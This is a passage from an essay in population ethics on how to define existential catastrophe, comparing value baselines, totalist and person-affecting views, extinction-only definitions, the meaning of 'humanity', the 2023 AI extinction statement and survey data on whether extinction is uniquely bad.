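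MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, animals hardly suffer, and Earth is a natural paradise. A good test of the two baselines is to ask whether a decision that made this future certain, and ruled out anything better, would be an existential catastrophe.

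Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. "Best feasible" means about as good as the luckiest one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. The paper uses gambles to measure everything in between, so a guaranteed future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

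In one of their examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on views that put an upper limit on value, but only 0.0001 on a view with no such limit, because it leaves nearly all of the reachable universe unused. A chart at the start of their essay implies that the future's expected value today is 0.08, since it shows an 80 percent chance that humanity avoids a near-worthless future and an average value of 0.1 if it does (0.8 × 0.1).

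| View of value | Common-sense utopia | Compared with the best feasible future (1) | Compared with today's expectation (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | 0.0001 | Loss of 99.99% | Loss of about 99.9% |
| Upper limit | 0.8 | Loss of 20% | Tenfold gain |

For these numbers, whether locking in the utopia is an existential catastrophe depends on one's axiology, not on the baseline. If value has no upper limit, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe under either baseline and either cut-off. If it has one, the lock-in is never an existential catastrophe, and it is a eucatastrophe compared with today's expectation.

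The chart's figure of 0.08 is illustrative, but replacing it would probably not change these answers. If there is an upper limit and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the loss can't exceed 20 percent, because today's expectation can't be higher than 1. If there is no upper limit, the loss is more than half, and the utopia counts as a catastrophe, as long as today's expectation is above 0.0002. Anyone who gives humanity a better than one in 5,000 chance of reaching the best feasible future would put it above that.

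The baseline matters for values in between. Suppose that the utopia is worth 0.2. Locking it in would lose 80 percent of the value of the best feasible future, which makes it an existential catastrophe under the lower cut-off. But if the expected value of humanity's future is 0.08 today, locking in the utopia would multiply that by two and a half, which makes it a eucatastrophe. Today's expectation seems a more sensible baseline for anyone who has to make the decision, because an outcome that improves on it is not a disaster just because a better one was feasible.

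With a 50 percent cut-off and an expectation of 0.08, locking in the utopia is not an existential catastrophe if the utopia is worth at least 0.04. Someone who thinks it is worth that much should be willing to choose a guarantee of the utopia over a gamble with a 4 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 96 percent chance of extinction. Most people would probably choose the utopia without much hesitation. MacAskill and Assadi report that, on their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify a 99.9 percent risk of extinction when the utopia is on offer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such intuitions are probably a poor guide, because most of the moral views they find plausible treat only a narrow range of futures as nearly the best.

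Even on those views, humanity could end up in the utopia without an existential catastrophe in the 2015 sense, which requires an event. People might keep the freedom to settle other galaxies but never do so. Greaves says it is natural to count the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. An event that made settlement much less likely, such as a permanent and enforceable ban, could still qualify.

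Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, uses a separate term, "disappointing future," for one in which civilization lasts for millennia and nothing particularly bad happens, but humanity never comes close to achieving its potential. Compared with what humanity could have achieved, he thinks such a future would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, and possibly worse. The term lets people argue about how much would be lost without calling a happy world a catastrophe.

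Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, also wants to keep such cases separate. Under the usual terminology, even a peaceful worldwide rejection of the total view would be an existential catastrophe if it led people to stay on Earth. Arepo strongly favors the total view but still thinks this terminology needlessly biases the discussion.

Moorhouse acknowledges a related problem in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. A future can sound barren or hollow when he and MacAskill express its value as a tiny fraction of the best feasible future's. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that it is, since our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible even if all its harm and pain were gone.

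## Whether the loss-of-value definitions depend on a total view of population

None of the definitions that refer to potential or expected value mention the total view of population, on which every additional happy life makes an outcome better. Cremer and Kemp still count total utilitarianism among the beliefs behind them. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, but even Bostrom's lowest figure for the lives it would prevent is 10¹⁶, so on the total view most of the loss comes from lives that never begin. Someone who sees no loss when a happy person is never born will judge extinction, and every event the definitions compare with it, very differently.

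A critic who says the definitions depend on totalism could mean that their wording commits everyone who uses them to the total view, or that they pick out the intended events only if the total view is true. A critic could also accept the usual list of catastrophes but argue that only a totalist has reason to put preventing them ahead of almost everything else.

The claim about the wording is false. The terms "desirable", "potential" and "value" leave open what is valuable, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe. The claim about the list is harder to assess.

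### A sterilization and a plague

Suppose that each of the eight billion people now alive can expect another 30 units of welfare. If nothing goes wrong, 1,000 more generations of eight billion will follow, with 60 units per person. The living then have 240 billion units to come, and the unborn have 480,000 billion.

Consider two disasters. A sterilization makes every human being infertile, painlessly and forever. Everyone alive still enjoys their 30 units, but nobody is born again. A plague kills 60 percent of the living, after which the population recovers fully and all the later generations live as they would have anyway. Greaves's formula compares each loss with the loss from immediate, painless extinction:

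| Event | Loss on the total view | Loss on a view that ignores the unborn |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 480,240 billion | 240 billion |
| Sterilization | 480,000 billion (99.95%) | 0 (0%) |
| Plague | 144 billion (0.03%) | 144 billion (60%) |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, only the sterilization is an existential catastrophe on the total view, and only the plague is one on a person-affecting view that ignores the unborn. Most people in the field would want the total view's result, because the sterilization ends humanity, while the plague is a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers. Requiring the loss to be permanent may not help, because if only people now alive matter, the plague's damage lasts for the whole of the future that matters.

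But one can get the totalist's answer without being a totalist. Suppose that the welfare of unborn people counts for only a fraction w of what other people's welfare counts for. The sterilization then destroys

480,000w / (240 + 480,000w)

of the value at stake, which is more than half as soon as w is above 1/2,000. The plague stops qualifying once w is above 1/10,000. Alternatively, someone might care about the next generation as much as her own and not at all about anyone after that. For her, the sterilization destroys 480 out of 720 billion units, or two thirds, and the plague destroys a fifth. She agrees with the totalist about both events. Under the 90 percent cut-off, she would have to care about five generations.

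So the unborn have to count for something, but not necessarily in full. Other entries on the list require a stronger assumption. Under a permanent technological plateau, for example, all 1,000 generations could still exist and have good lives. Calling the plateau a catastrophe requires caring a great deal about the much larger populations or much better lives that technology might have made possible. The total view is the most familiar reason to care that much.

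The total view can also imply that an event is not an existential catastrophe. Suppose a permanent dictatorship leaves living people with 20 units of welfare each instead of 30, and later generations with 5 instead of 60. If the population stays at 8 billion, the dictatorship destroys about 92 percent of the value at stake. But if the regime wants as many subjects as possible and each later generation has 100 billion people, then each generation has 500 billion units of welfare, compared with 480 billion in the free world, so on the total view the takeover makes the future slightly better.

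The philosopher Owen Clifton raises this kind of problem in the abstract of a paper on extinction posted by Queen's University. He says the utilitarian view can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since the dystopia may contain more happiness overall. Anyone sure that the dictatorship belongs on the list therefore has reason to doubt that totalism is the right theory for deciding what goes on it.

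### Future people who will exist anyway

Many people who hold person-affecting views care about later generations. One is the independent researcher Michael St Jules, who took part in the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). St Jules doesn't think that ensuring future people exist makes things better for their sake, but if they are going to exist, he wants their lives to go well. He thinks improving the future is a higher priority than preventing extinction, because preventing extinction would save billions of people now alive, whereas improving the future could help far more descendants.

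MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist. A world takeover affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody living under the regime would have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, the regime has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On a strict person-affecting view, the dictatorship in the example therefore harms only the people alive when it begins. They lose 10 of their 30 units, a third of the value at stake, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

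St Jules accepts that we probably aren't benefiting particular future individuals. He points instead to "wide" person-affecting views. On these views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better that Alice exists than that Bob does, but it may be no better that either exists than that neither does.

On a wide view, everything that later generations lose under the dictatorship can count, which brings the total loss to 440,080 billion units. The loss from extinction is only the 240 billion units that the living would have had. The dictatorship's loss is more than 1,800 times this benchmark, so it easily qualifies. Unfortunately, very small changes also qualify. An event that made all later lives 0.03 percent worse would be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would be 144 billion units, the same as in the plague.

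The wide view also conflicts with Greaves's formula. Compared directly with extinction, the dictatorship is better, because living people get 20 units each and adding later people whose lives are barely worth living is neutral. Yet compared with the undisturbed future, the dictatorship loses 440,080 billion units, while extinction loses only 240 billion. No single scale can represent all three judgments, but the formula needs one because it subtracts the value of one outcome from the value of another. It requires an outcome's value to stay the same whatever we compare it with, though it doesn't require value to be a sum of welfare.

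In the same discussion, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that anyone who thinks it neutral to add happy people will run into trouble when ranking outcomes. He considers four outcomes involving up to four people, where a dash means that the person never exists:

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
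| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems better than A, because it has two happy people in place of one whose life is not worth living. B and C are equally good, because each has one person at 5 and two at 2. C and D contain the same three people, and welfare adds up to 9 in both, although Mogensen says that D has more. His argument still works if the totals are equal, provided that total welfare decides between outcomes with the same population. D is then as good as C, and so as good as B. If B is better than A, D is too. But D differs from A only in having an extra happy person, so anyone who thinks that adding this person is neutral has to deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen finds absurd.

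St Jules replies that how we rank outcomes can depend on which options are available. Mogensen answers that an outcome might come about without anyone choosing it, in which case there are no options for the ranking to depend on. Lukas Gloor objects to an earlier step, because he thinks D is better than C only if one of those worlds already exists. Someone planning the population of an empty planet could defend either, since merely possible people have no settled interests for the planner to satisfy.

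If Mogensen is right, we have to give happy unborn people some weight, and even a little weight is enough to make the sterilization a catastrophe. If St Jules or Gloor is right, people who share their views can still be horrified by a permanent dictatorship, but they will have trouble explaining why as a loss of some fraction of expected value.

### When extinction would be an improvement

Greaves's benchmark fails if humanity's survival has negative expected value. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and humanity's future is worth −100. Extinction then "destroys" −100, so under the 50 percent cut-off, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than −50. An event with no effect on the future destroys 0, so it qualifies. A reform that improves the future from −100 to −60 destroys −40, so it also qualifies. Extinction itself doesn't qualify, because −100 is less than −50.

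Views that give preventing suffering much higher priority than adding happiness can lead to this result. If the future contains 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, its value is negative for anyone who weights suffering more than 99 times as heavily as happiness. Tyler John, another participant in the 2025 discussion, expects suffering to be a very small part of what humanity's descendants produce. But the worst imaginable futures seem to him much more bad than the best ones seem good, which makes him less sure that he can set suffering aside.

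A totalist can have the same problem. Greaves cites writers who think humanity harms other animals so much that its early extinction would be good even by total utilitarian standards. The benchmark can also fail without becoming negative. If someone thinks the good and bad in humanity's future almost cancel out, then on their view extinction would destroy almost no value, and a minor setback may be more than half as bad as extinction.

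People with such views need the different benchmark that Greaves allows for, and she says its details would depend on why they think extinction isn't very bad. Her one example, for people concerned about animals, is to set the benchmark by the intrinsic value of human lives alone. Suppose human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is −150, so the future as a whole is worth −50. The benchmark is now 100. A permanent expansion of factory farming that increased the harm to −210 would destroy 60 units of value and count as an existential catastrophe, while a cookbook would not. This works for someone who thinks human lives are good in themselves, but someone who thinks human suffering already outweighs human happiness would still have a negative benchmark.

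### Reasons that do not add up welfare

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of all the good lives still to come. Others think humanity is valuable in itself and that we should preserve it.

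Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores the idea that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. This idea leads to the same answers as totalism about the sterilization and the plague, without counting any unborn person's welfare. Using it in Greaves's formula would require specifying how much humanity's survival is worth compared with people's lives. The sterilization would qualify under the 50 percent cut-off only if humanity's survival were worth more than 240 billion units, the total that living people have left to enjoy.

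Humanity's final value is a weaker reason for including the rest of the list. A dictatorship doesn't end humanity, so whether it damages that value depends on what makes humanity valuable. If humanity is valuable for its free thought or art, a regime that suppressed them forever might do such damage. A pleasant plateau would preserve humanity very well. But replacing humanity with happy machines, which might not be a catastrophe under Greaves's definition, might destroy what Frick wants to sustain.

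James Fanciullo argues against such additional values in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, saying that they inevitably lead to conflicts despite their initial appeal. A conflict could arise, for example, if humanity could survive only in misery. Humanity's final value would be a reason to keep it going, but the welfare of the people born into that misery would be a reason to let it end.

Another approach is to consider how extinction would affect people who are already alive. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler as saying that humanity's survival matters to us more than our own in one specific sense. He says that if we knew humanity was about to disappear, we would find it much harder to treat other things as mattering, and so to lead "value-laden lives". A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work whose results nobody would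 live to use.

If he is right, the sterilization does harm the living. Suppose they learn of it and despair reduces the value left in their lives from 30 units to 14. The loss is then 53 percent of the value at stake even if the unborn count for nothing, so the sterilization is an existential catastrophe on the strictest person-affecting view. But this argument depends on people knowing what is coming. It also applies less strongly to a plateau, since teachers would still have pupils and researchers would still have successors.

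Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also starts from living people in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), but she asks what would make causing extinction wrong. She is a contractualist, meaning roughly that she judges acts by principles people could justify to one another. On this approach, the pain, death and trauma of existing people count against causing extinction, but the loss of rational life and civilization does not, and neither does the fact that future people would never be born.

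By these standards the plague looks much worse than the sterilization, though causing either would be wrong. Victims of a dictatorship would also have strong grounds for complaint, but so would victims of many smaller and shorter tyrannies. Finneron-Burns's theory is about wrongness, so it doesn't rank outcomes as a loss-of-value definition requires. Nobody acts wrongly when a supervolcano erupts, for example, however many people it kills. A contractualist could therefore agree with her about what people may do and still use the total view to compare outcomes.

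Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption, shared by Finneron-Burns and Frick, that people who might never exist cannot have a moral claim to be born. If they could have even a weak claim, extinction would go against an enormous number of claims. Whether this would be a strong reason against extinction depends on whether many weak claims can add up to one, which contractualists often doubt.

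*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener 2021) offers further reasons from religious ethics. It draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, including the inclination to have children. On this view, individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity drove itself extinct, it would fail in that duty completely and irreversibly.

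Riedener's second reason concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. If we died out because of a technology we couldn't control, we would have overestimated our own powers and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. His third is that human beings have a special dignity because they can know God.

Riedener limits his argument to cases where people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence has replaced them. He says it has implications for other existential risks but does not explore them. People who caused the sterilization would violate the duty to have children, but a dictatorship that let its subjects raise families would not. The argument about pride doesn't apply to extinction by an asteroid. It also seems to favor a modest plateau over Bostrom's ambition to control nature as fully as possible. A Thomist and a transhumanist could therefore work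 together against engineered pandemics while having almost opposite views of technological maturity.

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), James Lenman argued that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter whether humanity dies out sooner or later. Trisel finds this convincing in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004). According to the summary of Lenman's paper, people can still reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work. This is a reason to want the next few generations to exist, but not obviously the thousandth. That reason is weaker if the successors would suffer, so it may count in favor of letting humanity end under a cruel enough dictatorship.

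Handfield thinks our descendants are likely to face a conflict between loyalty to their own people, which is a reason to live on, and an impartial duty to end the species. The loss-of-value definitions don't specify which standpoint to judge from. If the loyal standpoint is the right one, extinction may be a catastrophe for humanity even though it makes the universe no worse.

### Who should put these catastrophes first?

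One argument for making it a very high priority to prevent extinction doesn't depend on the value of future people. MacAskill pointed out in the 2025 discussion that the US government values reducing Americans' risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. With about 340 million Americans, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much. Tremlett, who organized the discussion, doubts that a figure meant for much smaller decisions is informative about extinction. Even if it is, the argument applies almost as well to a plague that kills 60 percent of people, and it gives no reason to prevent a plateau.

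The usual argument for prioritizing the prevention of existential catastrophe is Bostrom's arithmetic, which depends on the number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp argue that other moral theories give people reasons to care about extinction, such as duties between generations, but not reasons to be strong longtermists.

MacAskill thinks the future can matter much more than the present even if value isn't proportional to the number of happy people. He is uneasy about giving up common-sense utopia for a 10 percent chance of a utopia twenty times as large and a 90 percent chance of extinction, although on the total view the gamble is worth twice as much. But he says every alternative to the total view also has serious problems, and he isn't excited about any theory.

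How much future people count for can change our priorities even when it doesn't change what we call an existential catastrophe. Suppose we can either reduce the chance of the sterilization by one percentage point or prevent a plague that is otherwise certain. For a totalist, the first option is worth 4,800 billion units and the second 144 billion, so a totalist chooses the first. Someone who cares fully about the next ten generations, and not at all about later ones, also classes the plague as a lesser disaster and the sterilization as an existential catastrophe, since it destroys 95 percent of what she values. But for her, the one percentage point is worth only 48 billion units, so she should prevent the plague. If she followed maxipok, she would make the wrong choice by her own standards.

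## Counting only human extinction

If only human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the sterilization is one and the plague is not. A totalist, who gives weight to the unborn, and someone who cares only about the living can agree on this classification even if they disagree about how bad each event would be.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a definition like this before proposing their own, covering any event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like its natural boundary and find it easy to understand, but they think it is too narrow because it leaves out the permanent dictatorship. They still advise saying "extinction risk" instead of "existential risk" whenever the simpler term will do. "Existential risk" is jargon, and much of the time all the definitions cover the same events.

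This is good advice as long as the estimates are changed to match the new term. Journalists and a minister reported Ord's one in six, which is his estimate for existential catastrophe, as a chance of extinction.

An event can cause extinction without killing everyone at once. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that a human population needs a minimum number of people, perhaps as few as 150 or as many as 40,000, to have enough genetic diversity to persist. A plague that left a hundred survivors might therefore cause human extinction, even if the last human died centuries later.

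### Which beings count as humanity

The most obvious wording refers to the extinction of the human species. In 2015, Torres found a version of it on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's website, which described an existential risk as one that threatens "the existence of our entire species". This wording gives the definition objective criteria, but it also creates what Torres calls the Problem of Good Extinction.

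Suppose that over millions of years natural selection turns humans into a new species, which Torres names *Gedanken experimentus*. Its members are wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we are. They know how to build technologies that could destroy the universe and how to ensure that nobody ever uses them that way. Because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, this is an existential catastrophe under a definition that counts only human extinction, even though nobody died early and most people would probably be glad to have such descendants.

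Some religious believers also hope for an ending that might look like extinction from outside. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that for most of Western history people accepted a Christian view that the world will end but humanity cannot disappear, because believers will live forever in heaven. Whether that would be human extinction depends on whether the people in heaven still count as humanity.

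Greaves's broad reading of "humanity" avoids the problem of good extinction. She bases it on two traits that make humans special. We are highly sentient, with more capacity for well-being than most other animals, and intelligent enough to have developed technology that greatly increased our numbers and living standards. If other beings with both traits replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also replaces "on Earth" with "Earth-originating", since people who lived equally well on other planets would have lost nothing that matters morally. Her final version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

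Greaves classes definitions of this kind as purely descriptive. That seems right about "intelligent" and "sentient", at least once someone has set a threshold for each. Torres asks what we should say if a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared chimpanzees, which are surely intelligent to some degree. Given a threshold, researchers could settle this by checking whether any survivors met it, without judging whether their survival was good.

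But Greaves chose the two traits because she considers them morally relevant, and someone with other values might choose differently. A footnote in her paper shows how much her choice depends on welfare. It describes a case in which AI without any feelings takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe, because it matters more fundamentally that many beings live well throughout the long future. Yet if there is a gap between the last human and the first of the new beings, intelligent and sentient life from Earth has died out. Her wording is therefore a stand-in for something she values, and this case can fit the wording even though what she values is preserved.

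Torres tentatively proposed putting the value judgment in the definition, so that an existential risk would be a risk to our current population "or any future population that we care about", including populations we would care about if we knew of them. This definition works well for *Gedanken experimentus*, because the loss of *Homo sapiens* is no catastrophe if we would welcome its successors. It also counts the uploaded extremist's massacre as a catastrophe, because we would not want his copies to replace us. But it works only if "we" care about the same successors, and much of the disagreement is about which successors to care about.

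### Human bodies and human flourishing

A definition can also use "humanity" to mean something narrower than the species. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which members of *Homo sapiens* survive but humanity arguably doesn't. In one, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In another, which she calls the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, so there is no more science, art or complex language. In the third, Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

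Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity has ended in all three cases, and also if uploaded minds or artificial intelligences replace us, even if they can do everything we can and enjoy their lives. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why human bodies might matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe who writes music and makes discoveries, but it can still matter to us that our own kind does.

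The different ideas of humanity give very different results. In the table, "intelligent" means capable of reasoning at roughly a human level.

| What happens | Humanity is *Homo sapiens* | Humanity is intelligent life from Earth | Humanity is intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines replace humans and live well | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
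| Unconscious machines replace humans | Extinct | Survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Survives | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Humans live on in permanent misery | Survives | Survives | Survives | Extinct |

The definition in the last column includes the permanent dictatorship again, because its subjects don't flourish. This may capture what people value about humanity, but it loses the clarity that made the word "extinction" attractive. Humanity could count as extinct while ten billion people were still alive, which would surprise anyone who heard the word. The definition also requires a judgment about how badly people have to live before they no longer flourish.

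The choice between these definitions could matter a lot if people ever create successors on purpose. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can use the resources. His proposal amounts to human extinction if "humanity" means only our species, but to a way of giving humanity a better future if the word includes our successors.

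Torres concludes that people who agree that "human extinction should be avoided" may agree only on the surface, because one of them may be working to create the successors that another dreads. Torres even calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains it. That seems too strong, because most people who say it mean at least that they don't want everyone to be killed, and a listener can understand this without knowing what they think of uploaded minds. But the statement leaves open whether they would accept a peaceful replacement of humanity.

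### When is extinction premature?

The word "premature" in Greaves's version needs its own standard. If that standard is how long humanity could physically last, then extinction is premature whenever humanity could have survived longer, and nobody has to judge whether longer survival would have been good.

This standard could also cover some disasters that people initially survive. Arepo considers disasters that trap humanity on Earth, such as a collapse from which people can't rebuild because they have already used up the most accessible coal and oil. People might live on for a very long time, but they would die out much sooner than if they had expanded into the universe. Because most of the lost value comes from this early end, Arepo suggests classing such permanent states as premature extinction.

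An extinction-only definition could then include unrecovered collapse. But it would also include the billion sustainable years that Cremer and Kemp describe, which few people will think of when they hear "extinction risk".

Extinction could instead be called premature if it happened before humanity had finished its important business. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave such business undone. Applying this test requires a value judgment about which business is important.

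The simplest solution is to name a date. A definition such as "every human being dies before 2100" requires no view about how long humanity ought to last. The date is arbitrary, but a researcher can choose it for a study without claiming that extinction in 2101 would be any better.

### Four subjects instead of one

Cremer and Kemp think that the standard definitions combine questions that people should study separately. They propose four subjects:

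- *Extinction ethics* asks whether human extinction would be good or bad, and why.
- *Existential ethics* asks which forms of society are good or bad, both now and in the distant future.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* asks what makes global catastrophes more or less likely.
- The study of *extinction risks* asks what makes human extinction more or less likely, including how smaller catastrophes contribute to it.

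The terms can be confusing, because Torres uses "existential ethics" for what Cremer and Kemp call extinction ethics.

A researcher could estimate the chance of extinction without settling either of the ethical questions. For example, people everywhere might freely decide not to have children. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while Torres sees nothing bad about it if it really is voluntary. People who hold either view could still agree that this would be human extinction, and study birth rates to estimate how likely it is.

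Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to stop asking whether a particular danger "is an existential risk". People who ask this about climate change have added up the predicted damage and considered whether it would kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much warming raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes, since one disaster can set off others. For example, a drought that could not kill everyone by itself might contribute to a war that could. This approach doesn't need a sharp line between extinction risks and lesser ones, but it does need a clear idea of extinction.

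The proposal to count only human extinction works better for collapse than for dictatorship. A collapse that kills billions of people is a global catastrophe whether or not civilization recovers, so researchers who study catastrophic risks would study it anyway. They could also estimate the chance of recovery without deciding how much recovery matters.

A permanent dictatorship that causes few deaths is not an extinction risk, and it is not a catastrophic risk either if catastrophes are measured by deaths. Cremer and Kemp leave it to existential ethics, which they describe as mainly philosophical. But whether a regime with total surveillance could prevent every rebellion for a thousand years is an empirical question, and philosophers are not especially well placed to answer it. Cremer and Kemp suggest that existential ethics could begin by specifying dystopias that are unacceptable under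 most theories of value. Their scheme still seems to need a fifth subject to estimate how likely those dystopias are.

Torres at first wanted to reserve "existential risk" for events that kill everyone, but *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) gives two reasons for putting dictatorship in the same category as extinction. First, a permanent and repressive world regime might rule out future lives worth living as effectively as extinction would. Second, people can't use the experience of either one to avoid the next, as they can after a disaster they recover from.

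These are good reasons to worry about both, but they don't require a single word for both. A government could have one team that studies extinction and another that studies permanent dictatorship, and compare their findings before approving a policy that affects both risks. But it might set up only the first team, because extinction is easier to define and has a more frightening name.

### A statement that many people could sign

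In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

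The signatories did not have to agree on why extinction would be bad. A totalist could sign for the sake of the trillions who might never be born, and someone who cares only about the living could sign for the eight billion people alive now. If the statement had referred to humanity's long-term potential, some of them might have asked whether that included settling other galaxies. The statement also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, most of which would not cause extinction, so signatories did not have to believe that extinction is categorically worse than other catastrophes.

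AI is also the danger for which the meaning of "extinction" matters most, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could be considered humanity's successor. Torres points out that if an artificial superintelligence killed everyone, humanity in Bostrom's broad sense would not be extinct. The statement doesn't specify which sense is meant. Presumably nearly all the signatories oppose a massacre, but they might disagree about whether people should ever hand the world over to machines peacefully.

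The statement also doesn't mention a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. Someone who fears this more than extinction could still sign, but governments would not learn her main worry from her signature.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

People might agree that human extinction would be terrible without thinking it would be uniquely terrible. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested for both beliefs in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said yes.

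For the second question, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or between 80 and 100 percent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

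They also gave some participants different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression.

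The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. The students and the existential-risk group saw only two of the versions. The table shows the percentage of those who ranked the outcomes as expected who also found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
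|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without further information, most people outside the field do not think extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that this is because people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. More people find extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterilization versions, which involve less immediate human suffering, although the increase for sterilization in the American sample was not statistically significant.

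The test is quite demanding, however. Let D be the badness of everyone's death and F the further badness of losing humanity's future, and suppose that the harm from deaths is proportional to their number. The difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying is then 0.8D, and the difference between 80 and 100 percent dying is 0.2D + F. The latter is greater only if

F > 0.6D.

With eight billion people alive, someone counts as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they think losing the future would be worse than 4.8 billion deaths. A person who thinks it would be as bad as four billion deaths cares a great deal about the future but does not meet this threshold.

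The exclusions also affect the percentages. About a third of the Oxford students who received no further information did not rank the outcomes as expected, so they never answered the main question. If we count them, 24 percent of that group found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19 percent of the equivalent British group, and the students look much less unusual. The effect of the very good future remains. Among everyone who saw that version, 67 percent in Britain and 65 percent at Oxford found extinction uniquely bad.

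It is less clear which part of the description changed people's answers. Participants who read about the very good future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and that humanity would definitely recover from the smaller catastrophe, whereas the reminder said only that it could recover. Some may have responded to the loss of culture or the certainty of recovery rather than to how happy future people would be.

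Still, the results give some support to a definition that covers more than extinction. If people set extinction apart because it would deprive humanity of a wonderful future, they have a similar reason to set apart a permanent dictatorship that would do the same. Schubert and colleagues didn't ask about dictatorships, though, and people might treat the two differently.

Of the 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad without the description. The group is small, but its gap with the public is very large, which supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field's values are unusual, even for the part of the definition that seems least controversial. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might come to agree if they reflected carefully, because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction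 uniquely bad. But this difference between people doesn't show that anyone would change their mind by thinking longer.

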